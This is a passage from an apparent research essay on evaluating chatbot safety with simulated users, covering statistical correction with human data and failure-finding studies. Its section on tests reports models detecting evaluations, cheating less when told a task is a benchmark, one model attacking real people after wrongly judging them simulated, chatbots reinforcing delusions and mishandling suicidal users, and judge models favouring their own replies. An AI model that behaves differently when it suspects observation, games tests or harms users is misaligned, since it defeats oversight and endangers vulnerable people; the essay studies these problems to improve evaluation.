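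The drift that Lin and colleagues describe is one reason simulated users might not react to a change as people do. A meteorologist can raise the wind speed in a simulated storm without altering the properties of air, because the program sets those separately. A language model has no separate setting for the user. It predicts the user's next message from all the text it is given, including the chatbot's latest message, so a change to the chatbot may also change the simulated user.

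Another reason, which *What People Almost Did* (2026) also raises, is that a simulator can match people's behaviour without matching their reasoning. For example, the simulated patient gives short replies because of its persona, whereas a real patient might give them out of shame.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that simulated samples reproduced several regularities in how people revise their beliefs, though it recommends human data for estimating the size of an effect. Adding a theory of behaviour to the prompt may also help. Li and Ji got more accurate effects by having models reason from values to action. Li and colleagues told models to weigh benefit, trust, effort and risk, which raised scores on the behaviour tests by about 3 points but lowered scores on attitudes by about 2. The gains are modest, and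 the second result is weak evidence because the behaviour score is flawed. But a theory of behaviour describes what causes people to act, so it makes sense that it would help more with reactions than with matching answers.

Developers can test their own simulators on changes they have already made. If a company added a warning for a random half of its users, it can check whether simulated users respond to the warning as those users did. Testing changes that people ignored would catch simulators that overreact, and testing at least one change that had a large effect would catch simulators that don't react at all. If a simulator correctly predicted how users responded to several warnings, the company would have some reason to trust its prediction for the next warning, but less reason to trust its prediction of how users would react if a chatbot suddenly refused to discuss the subject.

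## Correcting simulated results with human data

A company with some human data can use it either to decide whether to trust its simulator or to correct the simulator's answer. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that only correction can support firm conclusions about people. They write about simulated participants in psychology and social science, but most of the argument also applies to simulated users.

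### Arguing from similarity

Many researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in a few studies, then use simulated answers instead of people's in a related study. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. In the largest example they cite, researchers repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with language models, and up to 81% of the main effects had the same direction and statistical significance as in people. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a tendency to produce significant results regardless of whether the human results were significant.

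Hullman and colleagues draw on work in econometrics to give two conditions that would justify replacing people with a model. First, the model must not have seen the study materials in training, because its accuracy on familiar cases would then overstate its accuracy on new ones. Second, its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Small errors in simulated data can still distort estimates. Suppose simulated patients ignore a symptom 5 percentage points too often if they are young and 5 points too rarely if they are old. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is right, but the difference between the age groups is off by 10 points. In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

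Researchers can get around the problem of familiar materials by listing every case they care about and testing a random sample of those cases with people. The model's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the cases. An evaluator with a fixed set of personas could do this fairly easily. The condition about errors has no similar workaround, because confirming it would require the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace.

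Hullman and colleagues therefore accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as trying out a questionnaire or looking for hypotheses to test on people later. They reject it for confirmatory research, which tests a specific hypothesis or estimates an effect. A claim about how many patients a chatbot will harm needs evidence that meets at least the standard for confirmatory research.

Improving the simulator doesn't remove the difficulty. The method in *CUEing User Simulators* brought simulated success rates closer to the human rate of 61% when GPT or Gemini played the user, but with Llama the unmodified simulator was closest. Someone who had tried the method only with GPT could not have known this.

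### How the correction works

Statisticians have long used easily obtained predictions to make estimates from small surveys more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to predictions from any machine-learning system. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to language models that predict what people will do. It treats people as the gold standard and the model's answers as "potentially informative observations".

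In the hypothetical test of a health chatbot, 12% of 10,000 simulated patients got poor advice and stayed at home when they needed a doctor. Suppose the company picks 200 people at random from the patients the chatbot is meant for. It gives the simulator a written description of each person, then has the person and their simulated counterpart consult the chatbot separately. Of the 200 people, 44 (22%) get poor advice and stay at home when they need a doctor, compared with 24 (12%) of their counterparts.

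The simulation was 10 points too low in the matched cases, so the company adds 10 points to the result from the large simulation:

corrected estimate = S + (h − s) = 12% + (22% − 12%) = 22%

Here S is the rate among all 10,000 simulated patients, h is the rate among the 200 people, and s is the rate among their simulated counterparts.

In this example, the corrected estimate simply matches what the 200 people did, because S and s are equal. The simulation changes the estimate only when the matched cases are unusual. If 15% of the counterparts had stayed at home, the 200 people would seem to have had slightly riskier cases than most patients, and the corrected estimate would be 12% + (22% − 15%) = 19%.

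The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it does require that the 200 people and the 10,000 descriptions come from the same population, or that the company knows how to reweight them to match. Most current safety evaluations would not meet this condition, because their designers choose the mix of personas, as in VERA-MH. If a set of personas contains more severe cases than the human sample does, S − s partly reflects that choice, and running more simulations won't remove the error.

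The simulator also must not have learned from these 200 people's answers. The correction is right only on average over many possible samples, so the corrected result from any one sample of 200 people can still be misleading.

### When the correction helps

Score each person 1 for getting poor advice and staying at home and 0 otherwise, and call this Y. Let f be the same score for a simulated patient. With n matched pairs and N simulated patients in the large sample, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

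√( Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N )

The second term is tiny when N is 10,000. The first depends on how well the simulator predicts which people will stay at home. If r is the correlation between the paired scores, then in this example

Var(Y − f) = 0.172 + 0.106 − 0.269r

If r is 0.2, about 11 of the 24 counterparts who stay at home match a person who also stays at home, and if r is 0.6, about 21 do. About 5 would match by chance alone.

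The 200 people alone give a standard error of 2.9 points. With a correlation of 0.2, the correction raises it to 3.4, because the simulator's mistakes add more noise than its predictions remove. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.4. The correction reduces the standard error only when the correlation is above about 0.39.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this weakness by giving the simulation a weight λ:

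weighted estimate = h + λ(S − s)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight is

λ = N / (N + n) · Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

This comes to about 0.25 for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.6. With the best weight, the estimate is essentially never less precise than the one from people alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. Choosing the weight from the same people whose answers go into the estimate can introduce a small bias. To avoid this, researchers can choose the weight using half of the people, apply it to the other half, and then swap the halves.

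If the simulated sample is very large, n people with the best weighting are worth about n / (1 − r²) people without a simulation:

| Correlation | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, best weighting | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 points | 2.9 points | 208 people |
| 0.6 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 312 people |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 28%. The 10,000 simulated patients alone had given a far narrower interval, 11.4% to 12.6%, which probably missed the true rate. If the true rate is 22%, the uncorrected simulation was off by 10 points, about the typical error of a survey of 17 people.

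These formulas also imply that a simulator should be judged mainly by how well it predicts which cases will turn out badly. An error in its average matters little to the corrected estimate, because the human sample corrects for it. A simulator whose users stay at home half as often as real people do, but in the right cases, is more useful than one that gets the average exactly right but can't predict which patients are at risk.

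### How much simulations have added so far

The best evidence on correlations comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared each person with their "digital twin" in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20. The outcomes were mostly answers to surveys and experiments rather than conversations with a chatbot, but the twins had far more information than an ordinary persona contains.

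Studies that applied the correction report similarly modest gains. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, and the gain was at most 14%.

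The simulated patients of Bean and colleagues would have done about as well. Simulated and human scores for choosing the right course of action were weakly related, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.20 to 0.33 between individual answers, depending on the chatbot. With the best weighting, adding the simulated results to data from 200 people would have given an estimate as precise as one from 208 to 224 people alone. Those correlations are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios. The simulation would have added nothing to the estimate for naming a relevant condition, because the simulated and human scores were unrelated.

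Better models could raise the correlation, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people's inconsistency limits how well anything can predict them. The counts in the health example also limit the correlation. Only 24 counterparts stay at home, compared with 44 people, so the correlation could reach just 0.70 even if all 24 matched people who stayed at home. The 200 people would then be worth about 387.

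Whether these gains are worth having depends on the cost. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses prices of $5 for a person's answer and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, simulating 10,000 patients and the 200 counterparts costs $102. If the correlation is 0.2, this adds as much precision as eight more people, who would cost $40. Simulating only 1,000 patients and the counterparts costs $12 and still adds as much precision as about seven people, who would cost $35. If the correlation is 0.6, simulating 10,000 patients adds as much precision as about 109 more people, who would cost $545. Real patients who need a doctor the same day would cost much more than $5 each to recruit, so even a small gain in precision would be worth more.

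In the package's own example, the true effect is 0.30. The 200 invented people alone give an estimate of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.13, and six ways of adding predictions give estimates between 0.15 and 0.37, with standard errors of about 0.10. But the code generates better predictions than the evidence supports. They correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other, more than three times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found.

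Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the simulator's bias reliably would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. With a correlation of 0.2, they probably would be.

### Why the corrected estimate deserves belief

Winsberg wants to explain how a simulation can deserve belief when there are too few observations to check it against. The corrected estimate of 22% doesn't need such an explanation, because the argument for it doesn't depend on psychological theory, clinicians' judgement or the model's training on human text. If the company replaced the language model with a coin toss, the best weight would be close to zero, and the estimate would still be right on average. A better simulator only makes the estimate more precise.

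The case for the 22% depends on the 200 people being a fair sample of the chatbot's patients, not on principles for model building. The corrected study therefore seems to be a survey or experiment aided by a simulation, although Winsberg doesn't discuss this method. Background knowledge still matters, but mostly the kind any survey needs, such as whether the people who agreed to take part differ from those who refused.

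The human data support the correction only for the kinds of people sampled. If the 200 people all had illnesses that required a doctor the same day, the data give no evidence that the correction holds for patients with mild colds. An overall correction can also be badly wrong for particular groups. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate needed to be raised by 0.6 points for speakers of Standard American English and lowered by 10.6 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a company wanted a separate figure for each of four equal groups, it would have 50 people in each and a standard error of about 6 points.

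Rare harms are even harder to correct for. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 1,000. A sample of 200 people would contain no such conversation 82% of the time. If their simulated counterparts had none either, the measured correction would be zero for every person, and the formula would make the corrected estimate look extremely precise. But finding no cases among 200 people only rules out rates above about 1.5%.

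The company would also struggle to collect the human data in the health example, because it can't ethically watch 44 people stay at home when they need a doctor. It could ask healthy volunteers to imagine the symptoms, as Bean and colleagues did, but the corrected estimate would then describe those volunteers rather than patients. Records of real conversations could help correct the estimated share of patients who get poor advice, but would rarely show what those patients did next. Evaluators of mental-health chatbots face the same problem, which is often why they simulated users. Correction is easiest for subjects like customer service, where evaluators could have studied people instead of simulating them.

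### Carrying a correction to a new version

A developer might reply that nobody needs to repeat the human study every time the chatbot changes. If simulated patients were 10 points too low with the old version, the company could add 10 points to the result for the new one. Suppose simulated patients get poor advice and stay at home 8% of the time with the new version. The carried-over estimate is

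8% + (22% − 12%) = 18%

The same sum in a different order shows where the 18% comes from:

22% + (8% − 12%) = 18%

This is the old human rate plus the *simulated* effect of the update. No person has used the new version, so the company relies on the simulator to predict how people will react to the change. Simulators have often failed at this, sometimes because changing the chatbot also changes the kind of user the model simulates.

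Hullman and colleagues describe Perkowski's formal version of the assumption, in which each simulated answer equals the human answer plus a bias specific to the person, a bias specific to the condition, and random noise. The personal biases cancel when researchers compare two conditions with the same people, but the simulated effect is right only if the condition bias is the same in both. If simulated patients are 10 points too low with one version of the chatbot, they must also be 10 points too low with the other.

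An update to the chatbot might change the gap between simulated and real results. Suppose the new version asks patients more questions before giving advice. Real patients had left out more symptoms than simulated ones, so their rate could fall from 22% to 11%. The estimate of 18% would then be 7 points too high. An update could also make the advice more thorough but harder to follow. If simulated patients understood it and real ones didn't, the company could report an improvement even though the chatbot had become more dangerous.

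Even if the simulator's fault stays the same, it is unclear how to correct a new result. In the old result, people stayed at home 10 percentage points more often than simulated patients, or 1.83 times as often. The company could therefore add 10 points to the new simulated rate or multiply it by 1.83. These corrections turn a simulated rate of 8% into 18% or 15%, and a rate of 2% into 12% or 4%. Data from one version can't show which correction is right.

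Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a similar correction carries over from one chatbot to others. They corrected a cheap AI judge's scores for chatbot replies, using GPT-5's ratings in place of expensive human ones. A correction fitted to one chatbot held for three others, including a near copy and a version with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average, a big error when a typical score might be 0.72. These results give some reason for optimism that a correction will still hold after a small update to a chatbot. But a judge only reads a finished reply, whereas a simulated user's reaction also affects the rest of the conversation, so corrections to simulated users may carry over less well.

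Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new version with a small fresh sample and, if the check fails, refitting the correction or not reporting absolute scores. This is good advice when ratings are cheap, but with people, a small check can easily miss a large change. Suppose the company tests the new version with 50 new pairs, the correlation is 0.2, and the true correction has changed by 10 points. The difference between the old and new measured corrections would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the check would miss the change nearly three times out of four. A check with 200 new pairs would be more reliable, but it would also let the company calculate a new corrected estimate directly.

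A long record would make it more reasonable to carry the correction over. If the company had measured the correction for ten earlier updates and it had always stayed near 10 points, the company would have some evidence that the next similar update wouldn't change it much. The company would then be trusting a technique because of its past success, as physicists trust artificial viscosity. It would again be relying on a principle for model building, but one it had tested.

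Replacing the simulator is much less of a problem than replacing the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers and showed that corrections differ between simulators, so a new simulator needs a new correction. However, the human results remain valid as long as the chatbot stays the same, so the company doesn't need to recruit anyone. It can give the same 200 descriptions to the new simulator, compare its answers with what the 200 people did, and calculate the new correction.

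## Using simulated users to find failures

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a chatbot *can* give dangerous advice doesn't need 200 matched people. One bad conversation may be enough. Suppose a simulated user writes that he has stopped taking lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, because he has never felt better, and the chatbot congratulates him. The evaluator can then argue as follows:

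1. A person could send these messages.
2. The chatbot would answer a person as it answered the simulated user.
3. Therefore the chatbot can fail in this way in use.

The conclusion is not about typical users, so it is still true if only one user in 50,000 ever writes like this, or if the simulator behaves nothing like people in every other conversation. Once someone who knows patients has judged the messages plausible, it doesn't matter that a language model wrote them, since a novelist could have written the same ones.

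Winsberg expects simulators to have reliable principles for modelling whatever they want to learn about. Here the evaluator only needs to recognise messages that a patient might send, without knowing how to produce them in the right proportions. Clinicians probably know patients well enough to do this. The second premise is about the chatbot, and the evaluator can defend it as an experimenter would, by arguing that the chatbot she tested is the same kind of thing as the one people use.

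Estimating a failure *rate* or making a claim about harm would require further premises about how often people send such messages and what they do after reading the reply. The man with bipolar disorder might ignore the congratulations, or have a psychiatrist who notices within the week.

Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the second premise should be that the chatbot is about as likely to give this answer to a person as to the simulated user. No person will type exactly the same words, so a failure that disappears when the evaluator slightly rewords a message matters much less than one that persists through ten rewordings. She can find out which kind she has by rerunning the conversation with reworded messages, which takes very little effort.

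### The failures in SIM-VAIL

In SIM-VAIL, 30 simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities had 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning replies when the user showed signs of psychosis or mania, and replies tended to get worse as the conversation went on. The risk was highest when a chatbot's ordinary supportiveness reinforced the user's illness. For example, encouragement is good for most people with a new project, but it can be bad for someone in a manic episode.

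The team showed 27 doctors a set of 375 exchanges, each a message and the chatbot's reply, and asked whether they could imagine a real person saying this to a chatbot. That question matches the first premise of the argument almost exactly. Of the 488 ratings, 44% were "reads as genuine", 36% were "broadly plausible" and 1% were "clearly artificial". The team had chosen the exchanges so that the worst replies were about as common as the harmless ones, which is sensible because plausibility matters most where the chatbot failed.

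These ratings are good evidence about single messages but weaker evidence about whole conversations. The median conversation had eight turns, and each message could be plausible even if nobody would send all of them in a row. It is also unclear how many of the doctors had treated psychosis or mania. Only ten named a specialty, and they were six family doctors, three non-specialists and an anaesthetist. However, three psychiatrists wrote the user profiles.

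The argument depends on the plausibility of the specific conversation that contains the failure, which an average rating can't establish. About a fifth of the ratings fell below "broadly plausible", and if most of the failures followed messages with those low ratings, the argument would be weak despite the good average. A developer can avoid this problem by asking a clinician to read that conversation from the first message to the failure.

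Instructing the simulated users to provoke failures would ruin an estimate of how often failures occur, but it doesn't undermine the argument that they *can* occur. People do press chatbots for agreement, and deliberately trying to provoke failures will uncover more of them. The instructions also prohibited asking for methods of self-harm, so the failures didn't depend on requests that a chatbot should obviously refuse. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their simulated users as "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients", but showing that failures can occur doesn't require such calibration.

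Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the conversations with Petri, an open-source program that can let the simulated user write the beginning of the chatbot's reply. Ordinary users can't do this, so a failure that depended on it might not happen with a real person. An evaluator should set such conversations aside.

The argument also depends on the reply really being a failure, and the doctors often disagreed about that. Two doctors' scores for the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a doctor's score and the automatic judge's. Weilnhammer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a clinician, but a single clinician's rating of a single exchange doesn't seem very reliable. This hardly matters for the most blatant failures, but if a reply is only a little too reassuring, a developer should probably ask several clinicians before calling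 it a failure.

### Simulated delusions and suicidal crises

Evaluators can strengthen the first premise by basing simulated users on real cases. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) collected 40 reports of real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined details from these cases into 30 personas, such as people who believe that the chatbot is conscious or that they have received a divine revelation. Because real people have had conversations of this kind, it is easier to believe that a person could send the messages the simulated users send.

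Each persona talked with six language models, both as a user who was distressed and deluded and as one who was only distressed. When the user was deluded, Llama 3.3 70B at least partly confirmed the delusion in 41% of its replies, and three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in under 5%. The models detected the distress about equally often in both cases, but suggested help up to 4.5 times less often when the user was deluded. This comparison shows developers that these models can respond properly to distress but do so less often when a delusion comes with it.

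The second premise is less secure in this study. Aquilina and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and had each model always choose the most likely next word. A product that reasons before it answers, or that samples its words, might reply differently.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, dealt with this problem by testing products through their public interfaces. Their simulated users played people who were thinking about suicide or planning it, and held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots. The judge model counted an average of 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation with the companion apps and 5.0 with the general chatbots.

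These conversations include the effects of whatever instructions and filters the companies have added, which SIM-VAIL had to leave out, so the system tested differs little from the system in use. But companies update their products without notice, so the results of Liao and colleagues describe the products as they were in mid-2026. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations. Six experts reviewed the test's definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the labels that GPT-5.4 assigned. Even the two safest chatbots, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, received at least one harmful label in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgements by the chatbots. A developer should read the chatbot's reply before citing any one of them as a failure.

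### When a system suspects a test

A chatbot may answer a distressed user differently if it detects signs that the user is part of a test. This threatens the test's internal validity, because the answer then depends on something other than the user's words. Physicists studying fluid in a tank don't have this problem, but psychologists have a similar one when participants guess the purpose of an experiment.

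Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was in an audit. They used a judge model to check for signs such as a chatbot mentioning role-play or saying it was being tested.

A more recent result looks very different. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. AISI published the figure in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 also reported it in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

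The two findings are compatible. Mythos 5.2 is much newer than any of the nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL, and the tests were different. The 96% counts runs in which the model *considered* the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't show how often the model decided that it was, or whether it then behaved differently. SIM-VAIL's judge could score only the text it was given, and a model can suspect a test without writing so. Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Mythos 5, says that awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized". The SIM-VAIL result is therefore better evidence that the chatbots didn't mention a test than that they didn't notice one.

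There is some evidence that suspicion affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is reasonable, since an evaluator would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to interpret the audit results.

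In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative, and an agent cheating on a task is very different from a chatbot talking to a suicidal user. But if a chatbot's failure rate fell by the same proportion when it recognised a test, the test would show only about a fifth of its failures.

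Suspicion can either strengthen or undermine the argument from a found failure. If it makes a chatbot more careful, a failure in a test is more worrying, because the chatbot failed despite being careful. But suspicion could also make a chatbot less careful. It might take a user's delusion for fiction and play along, though it would have responded properly to a person it believed was real. The second premise would then be false.

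During one of AISI's own security tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for chatbots too, because a chatbot could wrongly decide that a real patient is simulated.

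Making the simulated user more realistic can remove only some of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) separates awareness that comes from an unrealistic simulation from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better writing could prevent the first kind. But a message about a suicide plan might look like a test however natural the wording, because evaluators send chatbots so many of them.

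Real messages seem to help a good deal. In deployment simulation, a model writes new replies to conversations that people have already had with a chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. All three rates in the simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in traditional tests were much higher. But the method needs real conversations, which outside evaluators seldom have. It also can't show how the person would have responded to the new reply, so an evaluator would still need a simulated user to continue the conversation.

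### What a clean result shows

Suppose a company runs 3,000 simulated conversations and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But this is the rate for the same simulator, personas and test conditions.

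Even for other personas of the same sort, the bound can be much weaker. Suppose the company ran 30 personas 100 times each. If each persona either always causes a failure or never does, the company has effectively made only 30 observations, and the same calculation with 30 in place of 3,000 gives a bound of about 10%. To find rare failures of this kind, the company should write more personas rather than rerun the same ones.

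For real users the problem is worse. Let c be the share of real conversations that resemble the simulated ones, and let b be the bound on the failure rate in those. The simulation provides no information about the other conversations, so in the worst case the chatbot fails in all of them. The most the company can then say about the overall failure rate R is

R ≤ c · b + (1 − c)

If 90% of real conversations resemble the simulated ones and b is 0.1%, the failure rate could be as high as 10.1%. If the company runs 3 million simulated conversations instead, b falls to 0.0001%, but the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from messages the simulator never produces, so running more simulations barely reduces it.

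Nobody expects a chatbot to fail in every unfamiliar conversation, so the true rate is probably far lower. But that expectation comes from other evidence, such as records of real conversations or experience with similar chatbots. The company would also have to estimate c, which is difficult without looking at what people write.

Finding a failure doesn't have this weakness, because one plausible conversation is enough to show it, whereas a claim that the chatbot is safe has to cover every conversation people might have with it. If the chatbot also behaves better when it suspects a test, the 0.1% is too optimistic even for people who send exactly the same messages as the simulated users.

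A result with almost no failures can also depend on the simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5's almost perfect score in SIM-VAIL got worse when GPT-5 replaced both the simulated user and the judge, perhaps partly because GPT-5 tried things that the first simulated user didn't.

A result with few or no failures still has some value if the same simulated users have found failures elsewhere. The simulated users that drew almost no concerning replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew many from other chatbots, so Claude evidently resisted something that the others didn't. The same result would have almost no value if the simulator had never found a failure in any chatbot.

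Evaluators could check this by planting a fault. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge similarly. They had Grok 4 write deliberately good and bad replies, and the judge told them apart almost perfectly. To test the simulated users, an evaluator could instruct a chatbot to ignore suicidal thoughts unless the user states them outright. If the simulated users always state them outright, they will never trigger the fault, and the evaluator will know that finding no failures with these users doesn't show how the chatbot treats people who only hint.

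### Ranking systems by the failures found

Suppose simulated users find 12 failures in one chatbot and none in another. The 12 failures are real discoveries about the first chatbot. The conclusion that the second is safer is less well supported, because it depends on the simulated users finding no failures there, so it has all the weaknesses of a clean result.

If some systems recognise tests more often than others, an evaluation could rank them in the wrong order. Suppose chatbot A fails with 6% of people and chatbot B with 4%. A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 10%, and neither fails in a test it recognises. In the evaluation, A fails 0.2 × 6% = 1.2% of the time and B fails 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% of the time. A therefore looks three times as safe as B, although it fails more often with people.

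A ranking also depends on which simulated users the designers include. In SIM-VAIL, Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse when the user was manic. A test with more obsessive-compulsive users and fewer manic ones would have shown a smaller gap between the Grok models and the others. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that leaderboards can mislead unless they specify which users a chatbot fails, what those users wanted, and when in the conversation the failure happens. The choice of judge also affects the ranking. When the team had four of the tested models score the conversations, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than the other models did. An evaluator should therefore not rank a model that is also the judge.

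Agreement between different tests can resolve some of these doubts. Claude models were among the safest in SIM-VAIL, in the study of delusions and in the study of suicidal crises, and Grok models did badly in both tests that included them. Claude played the user only in SIM-VAIL, while Aquilina and colleagues used a Qwen model and Liao and colleagues used Gemma, so Claude's good results can't all come from talking to a copy of itself. The differences were also large, such as under 5% against 41% for confirming delusions, and a small quirk in the simulated users is unlikely to explain such a gap.

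However, a chatbot that is unusually good at recognising tests could do well in all three, whichever model played the user. A developer could look for this by comparing the chatbots on real conversations, as in a deployment simulation, and seeing whether the order stays the same. She could also take the conversations in which one chatbot failed and have the others write the next reply. They would then all be answering the same messages, and each new failure would be a discovery whether or not it changed the ranking.
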